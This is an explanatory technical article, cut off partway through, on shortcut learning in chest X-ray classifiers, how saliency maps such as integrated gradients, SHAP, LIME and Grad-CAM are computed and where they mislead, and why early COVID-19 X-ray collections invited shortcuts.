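# Shortcut learning and saliency maps in medical imaging: the COVID-19 chest X-ray case and what would detect such failures

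## What is shortcut learning, and why do image classifiers do it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the correct answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a model might identify pneumonia on X-rays by the lettering in the corner of the film. It can do very well on every test its developers run but miss cases at another hospital where the lettering is different.

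A chest X-ray is a greyscale picture of the shadows that bones, heart and lungs cast when an X-ray beam passes through the body. Healthy lungs look dark because they hold mostly air, and fluid or infection shows as a paler patch. A classifier is a program that takes such an image and returns a score for some finding. To build one, developers collect images labelled positive or negative. A training procedure then adjusts the program's weights, usually millions of numbers, until the scores match the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple arithmetic.

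Developers keep some of the labelled images out of training and test the classifier on them afterwards. In this internal test, the images are new to the model but come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images. An external test uses images from other hospitals. The usual score for both is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A confounder is a factor other than the disease, such as the hospital or the scanner, that is linked to both the image and the label. If one hospital takes in sicker patients and also stamps its films in its own way, the hospital is a confounder, and its stamp will predict the disease.

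### Rules that pass the usual test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. Much later work builds on this definition, which comes from a process of elimination. Most rules that a network could implement don't fit the training images. Some fit those but fail on held-out images, which is ordinary overfitting, and internal tests exist to catch it. The rules that pass the internal test include both the intended rule and the shortcuts, and further testing on the same kind of data won't separate them. The feature behind a shortcut rule is also called a shortcut.

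In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position instead of shape. The training pictures could not have ruled this out, since shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separated the two classes. Shape is the "right" answer only because people expect it to be. The choice of architecture also matters. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

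A well-known parallel from animal psychology is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary movements by whoever asked the question.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the image can break. A feature can meet one definition but not another. Age raises the risk of many diseases, so a model that only estimates a patient's age is using a feature with a causal link to the label, but it still isn't assessing the lungs. The first definition is the most practical for medicine because a hospital can test for that failure.

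### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a single number, the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 for a confident correct answer (*p* = 0.99), 0.69 for a coin flip, and 4.6 for a confident mistake (*p* = 0.01). The training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the total loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats. The loss depends only on the model's probabilities and the labels, not on whether the model used the lungs, so the model can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers it.

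Suppose a developer has 500 positive images, all from source A, and 500 negative images, all from source B. Several early COVID-19 collections looked much like this. A medical sign in the lung appears in 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. The two sources also use different styles of marker in the corner of the film, so the marker perfectly separates positives from negatives. A rule based on the lung sign gets 400 positives and 450 negatives right, or 85% of the images, while a rule based on the marker gets all 1,000 right. Held-out images from A and B show the same pattern, so the marker rule also scores higher on the internal test.

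Now send both rules to a hospital that uses only marker style B, and say that 100 of its next 1,000 patients are ill.

| | Lung-sign rule | Marker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal accuracy | 85% | 100% |
| Internal AUROC | 0.85 | 1 |
| Ill patients found at the new hospital | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| False alarms at the new hospital | 90 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 89% | 90% |
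| AUROC at the new hospital | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The marker rule classifies everyone at the new hospital as healthy, so it detects none of the sick patients. Its accuracy is still one percentage point higher than the lung-sign rule's, because most people there are healthy. Even an external test would miss this failure if it measured only accuracy.

In this data set, the lung sign adds no information once the marker is known, because every film from A is positive whether or not it shows the sign. The statistically best predictor for these 1,000 images therefore ignores the lungs.

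The link between marker and diagnosis need not be perfect either. Suppose 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives carry marker A, and the marker and the lung sign are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The best possible predictor now uses both. A film with marker B and a clear lung sign has odds of disease of 8 × 1/9, or a probability of 0.47, while a film with marker A and no lung sign has a probability of 0.67. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the predictor therefore makes the same decisions as the marker rule. At the hospital where every film has marker B, it would still rank patients sensibly, with an AUROC of 0.85, but it would flag no one unless the cut-off were lowered.

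Researchers have built data sets of this kind on purpose. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell images with one cross from images with two, and placed a small box in the bottom left corner for one class and the bottom right for the other. When the corners were swapped, a standard network trained on 500 examples fell to an AUROC of 0, which means that it ranked every positive below every negative. That is much worse than guessing, and only a model that had learned the box thoroughly could score so low. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) planted shortcuts in medical images. When the artefact always went with the label in training, a model with standard training scored a perfect 1.000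 on images where the artefact agreed with the label. On images where it contradicted the label, the model scored 0.000 for a noise pattern and between 0.16 and 0.22 for a small square. A model trained on clean images scored 0.858 on the contradicting set, so the images did contain a medical signal that a model could learn.

The loss also partly explains why the network doesn't learn the lung sign in addition to the marker. How strongly an image changes the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, the size of the remaining error. Early in training, at *p* = 0.5, the effect is strong. Once the marker has brought *p* to 0.99, the same image has a fiftieth of that effect, so it contributes little to learning any feature the network has not yet picked up. This is known as gradient starvation. Geirhos and colleagues describe it more loosely, saying that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning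 once it has found a simple predictor.

### Why the easy feature wins

In the two-source example, the marker was the better predictor, so statistics alone can explain the outcome. But networks also rely on features that predict the label less well than the alternative, which needs a different explanation.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate simplicity bias with swans and bears. Colour alone separates white swans from all bears except polar bears, while shape separates them almost perfectly but takes a more complicated rule. They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make full use of it. They then generated data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly, but one could be used with a single straight cut and many others needed several. After training,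 they scrambled features so that they carried no information about the label. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled, but stayed essentially the same when all the complex ones were.

The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. They relied on the simple feature even when the researchers blurred it so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100%. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed examples) prevented this.

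*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that can make a feature seem "simple". Predictivity is how often the feature points to the correct label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The researchers made synthetic data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a stronger signal in the input. They compared each trained network with the best possible statistical classifier for the same data and counted only excess reliance on the shortcut as bias, since some use of a correlated feature is rational. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias.

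They also derived the trade-off for a very wide two-layer network, under some fairly strong approximations. With the standard nonlinear units, the network's sensitivity to feature 1 minus its sensitivity to feature 2 has the same sign as *a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂², where *a* is a feature's availability and *μ* is a quantity that grows with its predictivity. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*, so a feature with half the *μ* of the other has more influence if it is more than twice as available. In a linear network, the difference in sensitivity is always zero.

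Size is one thing that makes a feature in a picture more available. When Hermann and colleagues put the two features into the colours of a circle and a square, a standard image network over-relied on the circle once it was four times as large, even if it was the less reliable guide. This fits the familiar finding that networks classify animals by the background. Size explains reliance on a corner marker less well, because a marker takes up very few pixels. But a marker also has high contrast and looks nearly the same on every film, which should make it more available. A lung sign is faint, varies from patient to patient and overlaps with ribs. At least one study of medical images allows a direct comparison: in *Drop the shortcuts*, which examined demographic shortcuts, models detected patients' race with an AUROC of 0.948 and the radiological findings they were meant to detect with 0.744.

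One weakness of this explanation is that there is no agreed measure of "easy". *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and that papers on simplicity bias use different notions of a simple feature. Without an independent measure, the claim that networks learn the easy feature can become circular, with "easy" meaning only whatever the network learns. The experiments above avoid this problem only because the researchers fixed the difficulty before training, which no one can do for a real X-ray.

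Recent theory has concentrated on the order in which networks learn features. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) treat a network's output as a sum of components, each of which approaches its target at its own rate. A component's remaining error shrinks like e^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is training time, *η* is the step size and *λ* is a number specific to the component, so a component with ten times the *λ* is learned in a tenth of the time. Lim and colleagues show that in linear networks, the components with large *λ* follow the biggest clusters in the data. If most positive images share a marker, the marker defines a cluster. One of their test sets, which is close to the X-ray case, consists of handwritten digits with a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of 95% of the images in one class and 5% in the other. The fast components corresponded to the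 patch, and they kept a larger influence on the output after training had finished.

A shortcut can also hinder learning of the true signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small network. In their setup, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input, the shortcut, nearly always agrees with the label. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially fast, and the larger they get, the less the network learns about the other two inputs. By the time a network without the shortcut would have learned the task, accuracy tends to 1 where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 where it conflicts.

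That theorem assumes that conflicting cases become vanishingly rare. When they remain a fixed share of the data, the same researchers have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true signal, although it never drops the shortcut. Li and colleagues saw something similar with coloured digits, where the network learned the colour at once and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images made the bias worse, and smaller training batches made it milder. Whether a network learns the true signal therefore depends largely on conflicting cases, and the two-source data set has none, since it lacks positives from source B and negatives from source A.

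Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an answer in terms of compression. They treat a trained network as the shortest description of its labels, with a fixed cost for stating the rule and a running cost for every image that the rule predicts imperfectly. A crude rule is cheap to state and expensive to run. The better rule takes over once the number of images exceeds

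*N* = (extra cost of stating the better rule) ÷ (saving per image).

On coloured digits, the switching points predicted by the formula correlated at 0.976 with those observed in real networks. In the two-source example, the formula predicts that adding more films from A and B will never make a network switch from the marker to the lung sign, because the marker rule makes no errors there and the lung sign therefore saves nothing per image.

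The same work also found a risk in using large datasets. When each source left its own complicated watermarks in the images, networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, but networks trained on a lot of data memorised the watermarks, because the benefit of memorising them then outweighed the added complexity. If this carries over from digits to radiology, which nobody has shown yet, a larger collection from the same few hospitals could replace a crude shortcut with a subtler one.

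### Five kinds of shortcut

The confounders behind medical shortcuts include the hospital's workflow, the scanner, the imaging protocol and the mix of patients. Grouping shortcuts by how they look in the image is more useful for finding them, and gives roughly five kinds.

Some shortcuts are local marks, which appear in one part of the image. The standard examples on X-rays are the laterality marker (the letter L or R that shows the patient's side), hospital stamps, and the metal tokens that some hospitals put on the film. The surgeon's ink is another such mark in photographs of skin lesions. People think of these shortcuts first, probably because they can see them.

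Positioning is a less obvious shortcut. The beam can pass through the chest from back to front (the PA projection) or from front to back (AP), and AP is common for very ill patients because they cannot stand for a PA film. A model that recognises an AP film can therefore partly predict how sick the patient is without using any evidence from the lungs. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) treats this link between view and disease as well established, and reports training separate disease classifiers for PA and AP films to remove it.

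Shortcuts can also be global image properties, such as contrast, sharpness and the noise pattern of a particular machine, which are spread across the whole image and cannot be pointed to in any one place. These properties can be very easy for a network to pick up. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that learned from a few coarse, slowly varying components of the image although the fine detail predicted the label better, and it attributes this to gradient starvation. Using a single machine does not remove the problem. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, on a technique that makes images from sound and light, warns that sensors drift and software gets updated. If a study enrols its patients first and its healthy volunteers afterwards, the age of the sensor can predict the diagnosis.

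The fourth kind of shortcut is patient traits such as age and sex. Their signs also spread over the whole image, and doctors often cannot see them. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can identify sex and race from brain scans, while clinicians generally cannot. How strongly a model encodes a trait depends on the training data. In one public chest X-ray collection, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 51.3 years old and those without it 48.2. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports that when selected images were removed to widen this gap to about 11 years, models trained on the remaining images encoded age more strongly. However, a model can encode a trait without using it for the diagnosis.

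The last kind of shortcut is a sign of treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube is far easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of the lung. Doctors insert the drain after making the diagnosis, so a model that looks for drains will find patients who are already being treated but miss those who still need a diagnosis.

A shortcut can fit more than one of these categories. An X-ray can simultaneously reveal its hospital through a stamp, the contrast settings and the hospital's habit of taking AP films, so cropping out the stamp still leaves the other two clues. A shortcut's strength can also vary between data sets. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, reports that among X-rays labelled as showing no abnormality, signs of a shortcut based on sex were weak in one large American data set and clearly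 stronger in another.

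## How is a heatmap computed, and what does it measure?

A heatmap, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, gives each part of an image a score for its influence on a model's output. Researchers usually lay it over the image in colour. Depending on the method, "influence" can mean how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, or how far it would fall if someone covered the pixel. These two measures can differ widely for the same model and the same X-ray.

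A model with only two inputs makes the differences easy to see. Let *lesion* be 1 if the film shows a lesion and 0 if it doesn't, let *marker* work the same way, and let

score = 1 × *lesion* + 3 × *marker*.

A film with both the marker and the lesion scores 4. The model gives the marker three times the weight of the lesion, so a heatmap meant to expose shortcuts should show that difference.

### The gradient at a single image

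In a linear model like this one, the weights show directly how important each input is. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular image a linear formula approximates it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of that local formula as a heatmap. For a greyscale image, the value at pixel *i* is

|∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|,

where *S* is the score for the class and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. This is the input gradient. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, much like the calculation that tells the training procedure how to move the weights, except that here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels. High values mark the pixels that need the smallest change to affect the score most.

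For the two-input model, the gradient is 1 for the lesion and 3 for the marker. These values are the same for a film with neither, because adding a marker would still raise the score by 3. The gradient therefore measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how much each input contributed to a particular film's score. Some developers multiply the gradient by the input's value, which gives 0 for an absent marker.

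A worse problem is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* is the only thing that raised the output. Similarly, if a bold marker has already made a classifier certain, slightly dimming the marker doesn't change the output, so the gradient map can fail to highlight it. The method can therefore fail when a model relies most heavily on a shortcut.

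### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to add up gradients over a whole series of images. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline *x*′, an image that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs they suggest a black image. The developer blends the baseline gradually into the real image, computes the gradient at each stage, averages the results for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value:

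IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*.

Here *F* is the model's output and *α* runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In practice a sum replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value. For the saturating function with a baseline of 0 and *x* = 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2, the change in *x*, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

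Integrated gradients is meant to measure how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. In the two-input model, the gradients are 1 and 3 all along the path from the baseline to the image, so with a baseline of zeros, the lesion gets 1 and the marker gets 3. These add up to 4, the film's score.

But the result depends on the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar, among other things. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar would get zero importance for a patient whose level was zero, although that level would be fatal. Similarly, with a black baseline, black pixels in an image always get zero importance. Healthy lungs are dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline gives little importance to the darkness that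 makes them look healthy.

One way round this is to average over many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which draws its baselines from a collection of real images *D*, usually the training set:

EGᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ].

E is the average over baseline images *x*′ drawn from *D* and blending points *α* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A program draws one of each, computes the bracketed expression, and repeats this perhaps a few hundred times. The map now shows what accounts for the difference between the film's score and the average score in the collection.

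That change matters a great deal for shortcuts. The table below compares different baselines for the same model and the same film, which shows both the lesion and the marker. None of the baseline images shows a lesion.

| Baseline images | Lesion | Marker | Film's score minus average baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker (all zeros) | 1 | 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Half carry the marker | 1 | 1.5 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
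| All carry the marker | 1 | 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

When every baseline image carries the marker, the difference (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is zero for it, so the marker doesn't show up on the heatmap. The map highlights only the lesion, even though the model takes three quarters of its score from the marker. The calculation is correct, because the marker can't explain why this film scores higher than other films that also have it. But someone who reads the map as a list of what the model uses will wrongly conclude that it uses only the lesion.

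Real markers cover many pixels and seldom sit in the same place, so they would rarely cancel this neatly. A border or processing style shared by every film in a collection could come much closer to cancelling. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) audited COVID-19 classifiers with expected gradients, using the COVID-negative training films as baselines. In one of the data sets, the positive and negative films came from quite separate collections. Marks found only in the positive collection were therefore missing from the baselines and could show up in the heatmaps of positive films. Baselines from the positive collection would have tended to hide those marks. DeGrave and colleagues also recomputed several maps with films from their other data set as baselines and got similar results, which is a useful check on the choice of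 baseline.

No baseline is best for every purpose. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried random noise and a blurred copy of the image. Using the blurred copy gives more weight to fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred. On an X-ray, it would presumably highlight the sharp edge of a letter more than a diffuse haze in the lung.

### What the axioms guarantee

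Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to justify their method without judging heatmaps by eye. No experimental test they could think of could distinguish a flaw in the model from a flaw in the heatmap method, so they wrote down axioms, properties that any sensible method should have.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. *Sensitivity* requires an input to get a non-zero attribution if the image and the baseline differ only in that input and their outputs differ. It also requires a zero attribution for any input that the function does not depend on. *Implementation invariance* requires the same heatmap for any two networks that give the same output for every possible input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without this requirement,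 a heatmap could reflect the architecture as well as the function. *Linearity* requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its heatmap is the same weighted sum of theirs.

Integrated gradients is one of the path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity. Two inputs are interchangeable if swapping them never changes the function's output. Integrated gradients, which takes the straight path, is the only path method that also always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions when they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline.

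All of these axioms are about the mathematical function that the network computes, whatever its inputs represent. In the two-input model, every axiom would still hold if we swapped the names "lesion" and "marker". The axioms apply equally to a classifier that diagnoses COVID-19 from a letter in the corner of the X-ray and to one that uses the lungs, and the correct heatmap for the first classifier highlights the letter. They support a claim that the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses. They don't show whether it is plausible, meaning that it looks right to an expert, or whether the model is any good.

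Path-based methods guarantee faithful attributions only for differences between the input and the baseline. In the last row of the table, an input with a weight of 3 received no attribution because it was also present in the baselines. DeGrave and colleagues' claim that these methods provably attribute importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones needs this qualification.

### Hiding parts of the image

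Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. They wanted to know whether the model was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. The heatmap value for a position *u* is

*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with the square at *u*),

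which measures how much the model's output drops when that region disappears. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face changed the top prediction from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", since there was a ball in the picture too. In another, the strongest pattern in the network's last convolutional layer was the lettering on a car, but the output depended most on the wheel. A pattern can therefore be prominent inside a network without deciding the answer.

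In the two-input model, covering the marker lowers the score by 3 and covering the lesion lowers it by 1. Of the methods, covering part of the image is the closest to an ordinary experiment, but the covered image is artificial. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop only because the network has never seen anything like the altered image. In X-rays, a grey square over a dark lung also creates a pale patch that looks roughly like fluid.

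Occlusion can also miss shortcuts when any one of them is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a film has a hospital stamp and a distinctive letter, each with a value of 1, and the model's score is the larger of the two values. Covering either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns both an importance of zero, although together they account for the whole score.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, deals with this by considering every combination. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. For a set *F* of features, the attribution of feature *i* is

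*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. In other words, reveal the features one at a time in every possible order, note how much the expected score changes when *i* appears, and take the average. If "unknown" means absent, the stamp and the letter now get half each.

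For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times (its value minus its average value). The marker gets 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 if no film in the comparison set has it, 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 if half do, and 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 if all do. These match the values in the baseline table, so SHAP can miss a shortcut in the same way.

A feature that the model ignores can also get credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Suppose a model's score is 3 × *marker* and it ignores the lesion, but half the films in the data have both and the other half have neither. Learning that a film shows a lesion then raises the expected score from 1.5 to 3, because the marker must be there too. For that film, Lundberg and Lee's basic definition gives the lesion and the marker 0.75 each. If the calculation treats the features as independent, which they offer as a simplification,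 the lesion gets 0 and the marker 1.5. Researchers studying shortcuts need to report which version they used, because a shortcut is by definition correlated with the disease in the training data.

Methods that satisfy good axioms can also give different answers. Take the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, the input that limits the output, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

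An exact Shapley calculation uses every subset of the image regions. Fifty regions have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so programs approximate the values. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) estimated SHAP values for chest X-rays by expected gradients, with 50 films as baselines. "SHAP" in a medical paper may therefore refer to a gradient method with a particular choice of baselines.

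LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides regions too, but summarises the results with a simple formula. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the model on each copy, and then fits a linear formula *g* that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible. The fit minimises

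Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²,

where *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ lists its visible patches, and *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights form the heatmap, which shows which patches matter in a linear approximation of the model around this image. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies for each explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that superpixels cannot explain some models, such as one that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so no set of superpixels accounts for it. The same limit applies to contrast, sharpness and scanner noise in X-rays.

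### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM works on a layer deep inside the network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine them into a heatmap for one class. They first compute how the class score *y* changes with each cell of feature map *A*ᵏ, and average over the *Z* cells to get a weight for that map:

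*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.

Then they add up the weighted maps and replace negative values with zero:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ).

The result shows where in the image the network found the patterns that raise this class's score.

The heatmap is very coarse. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the DenseNet family and used images of 224 × 224 pixels. Inside the network, the grid shrinks from 56 × 56 cells to 28 × 28, then 14 × 14, and finally 7 × 7, according to *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020). DeGrave and colleagues and Chapagai and colleagues both used DenseNet-121. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its value also depends on pixels well outside that square, because each successive layer combines information from a wider area. A letter 16 pixels across fills a quarter of one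 cell. Larger images help only a little. The 320-pixel films that Chapagai and colleagues used gave a grid of 10 × 10 cells.

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray by interpolating between cells, which turns 49 numbers into 50,176 coloured pixels. The smooth contours look like anatomical detail, but interpolation adds no information. A highlighted area over the top of a lung may come from the lung, the collarbone or a letter beside the shoulder.

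A coarser heatmap locates objects less accurately. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed some of the last layers of a network that classifies photographs, which refined its grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. With five guesses allowed, the error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the modified network was slightly worse at naming them.

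Replacing negative values with zero discards all evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues do this to show only what supports the class, and because the maps sometimes highlighted other objects without this step. But negative values can also show a shortcut. If one hospital's marker leads a model to classify films as healthy, the marker's cell is negative in the map for "disease" and appears blank. A developer would have to map the opposite score to find it.

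### A map that only rearranges the score

Many networks, including DenseNet-121, compute the class score by averaging each feature map over all its cells, multiplying each average by a weight, and adding the results. An older method, the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, applies the same weights to the feature maps cell by cell, without averaging first. For these networks, Grad-CAM produces the class activation map with its negative values removed and its scale changed.

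Suppose a grid has four cells, and one feature map responds to lesions and another to markers, with weights of 1 and 3 as before.

| Cell | Lesion map | Marker map | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The class score is 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, and the average of the class activation map is also 4. This is no coincidence, since averaging and then weighting gives the same total as weighting and then averaging. Chapagai and colleagues write the general rule as

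Σ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *HW* (*z* − *b*),

where *M* is the map, *H* and *W* are the grid's height and width, *z* is the class score and *b* is a constant that the network adds at the end. The map is the score spread out over the image. It comes from the same feature maps and the same weights, so it cannot serve as a second opinion on whether the score is right, any more than an itemised bill can confirm that the prices are fair. If the network mistakes a rib shadow for a lesion, the score rises and the map lights up over the rib for the same reason.

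The map adds location, which the score leaves out. If the marker pattern moved to another cell, the score would stay at 4 but the map would change. Location can expose a model that relies on a corner of the film, but Chapagai and colleagues found that it barely helped identify individual errors at new hospitals.

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which breaks even the link between the heatmap and the total score. If we add a third feature map that responds to clear lung, with a weight of −2 and a value of 4 in the bottom right cell, the score drops from 4 to 2 and that cell of the class activation map becomes −8. Grad-CAM changes the −8 to zero, so the heatmap stays exactly the same even though the film now scores as much less suspicious.

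The exact identity needs the averaging step, so it does not carry over to vision transformers, a newer type of network that often lacks one. Integrated gradients has a similar property, completeness, that holds for any network. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline, so it also breaks down a score the model has already given.

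## Why did COVID-19 X-ray collections invite shortcuts?

In early 2020, hardly any public collection held chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals, so researchers in a hurry to build a classifier took images of the two groups from different sources. With data combined this way, a marker can predict the label better than the appearance of the lungs does.

### Where the films came from

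Most of the positive X-rays came from one public repository, the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, which Cohen and colleagues started in 2020. They gathered X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and doctors around the world uploaded more. The repository was small, with 144 frontal X-rays when Maguolo and Nanni downloaded it for *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection* (2020), and about 424 COVID-19 images by June 2020.

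The negatives came from archives hundreds of times larger than the collections of positives. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had released 108,948 chest X-rays, and Stanford's CheXpert collection had 224,316, from examinations between 2002 and 2017. Nobody in these archives could have had COVID-19, so the negative labels were reliable, but every negative X-ray was also years older than every positive one.

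A third popular source was a set of 5,863 X-rays of children, released for a pneumonia competition on the data science site Kaggle. In an early study, Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 X-rays from Cohen's repository with 50 healthy X-rays from this set and reported 98% accuracy. A network could achieve most of that accuracy by distinguishing adults from children.

Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) trained COVID-Net, the best-known early model, on COVIDx, a data set they assembled from five public repositories. COVIDx had 13,975 X-rays, but only 358, from 266 patients, showed COVID-19. All the X-rays without pneumonia came from a pneumonia challenge that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had built from the NIH archive, while most of the COVID-19 X-rays came from elsewhere. An earlier version of COVIDx had used children's X-rays as its healthy class, according to Maguolo and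 Nanni.

### High scores and reassuring heatmaps

In an internal test, COVID-Net classified 93.3% of films correctly. It found 91% of the COVID-19 films, and 98.9% of its COVID-19 classifications were correct.

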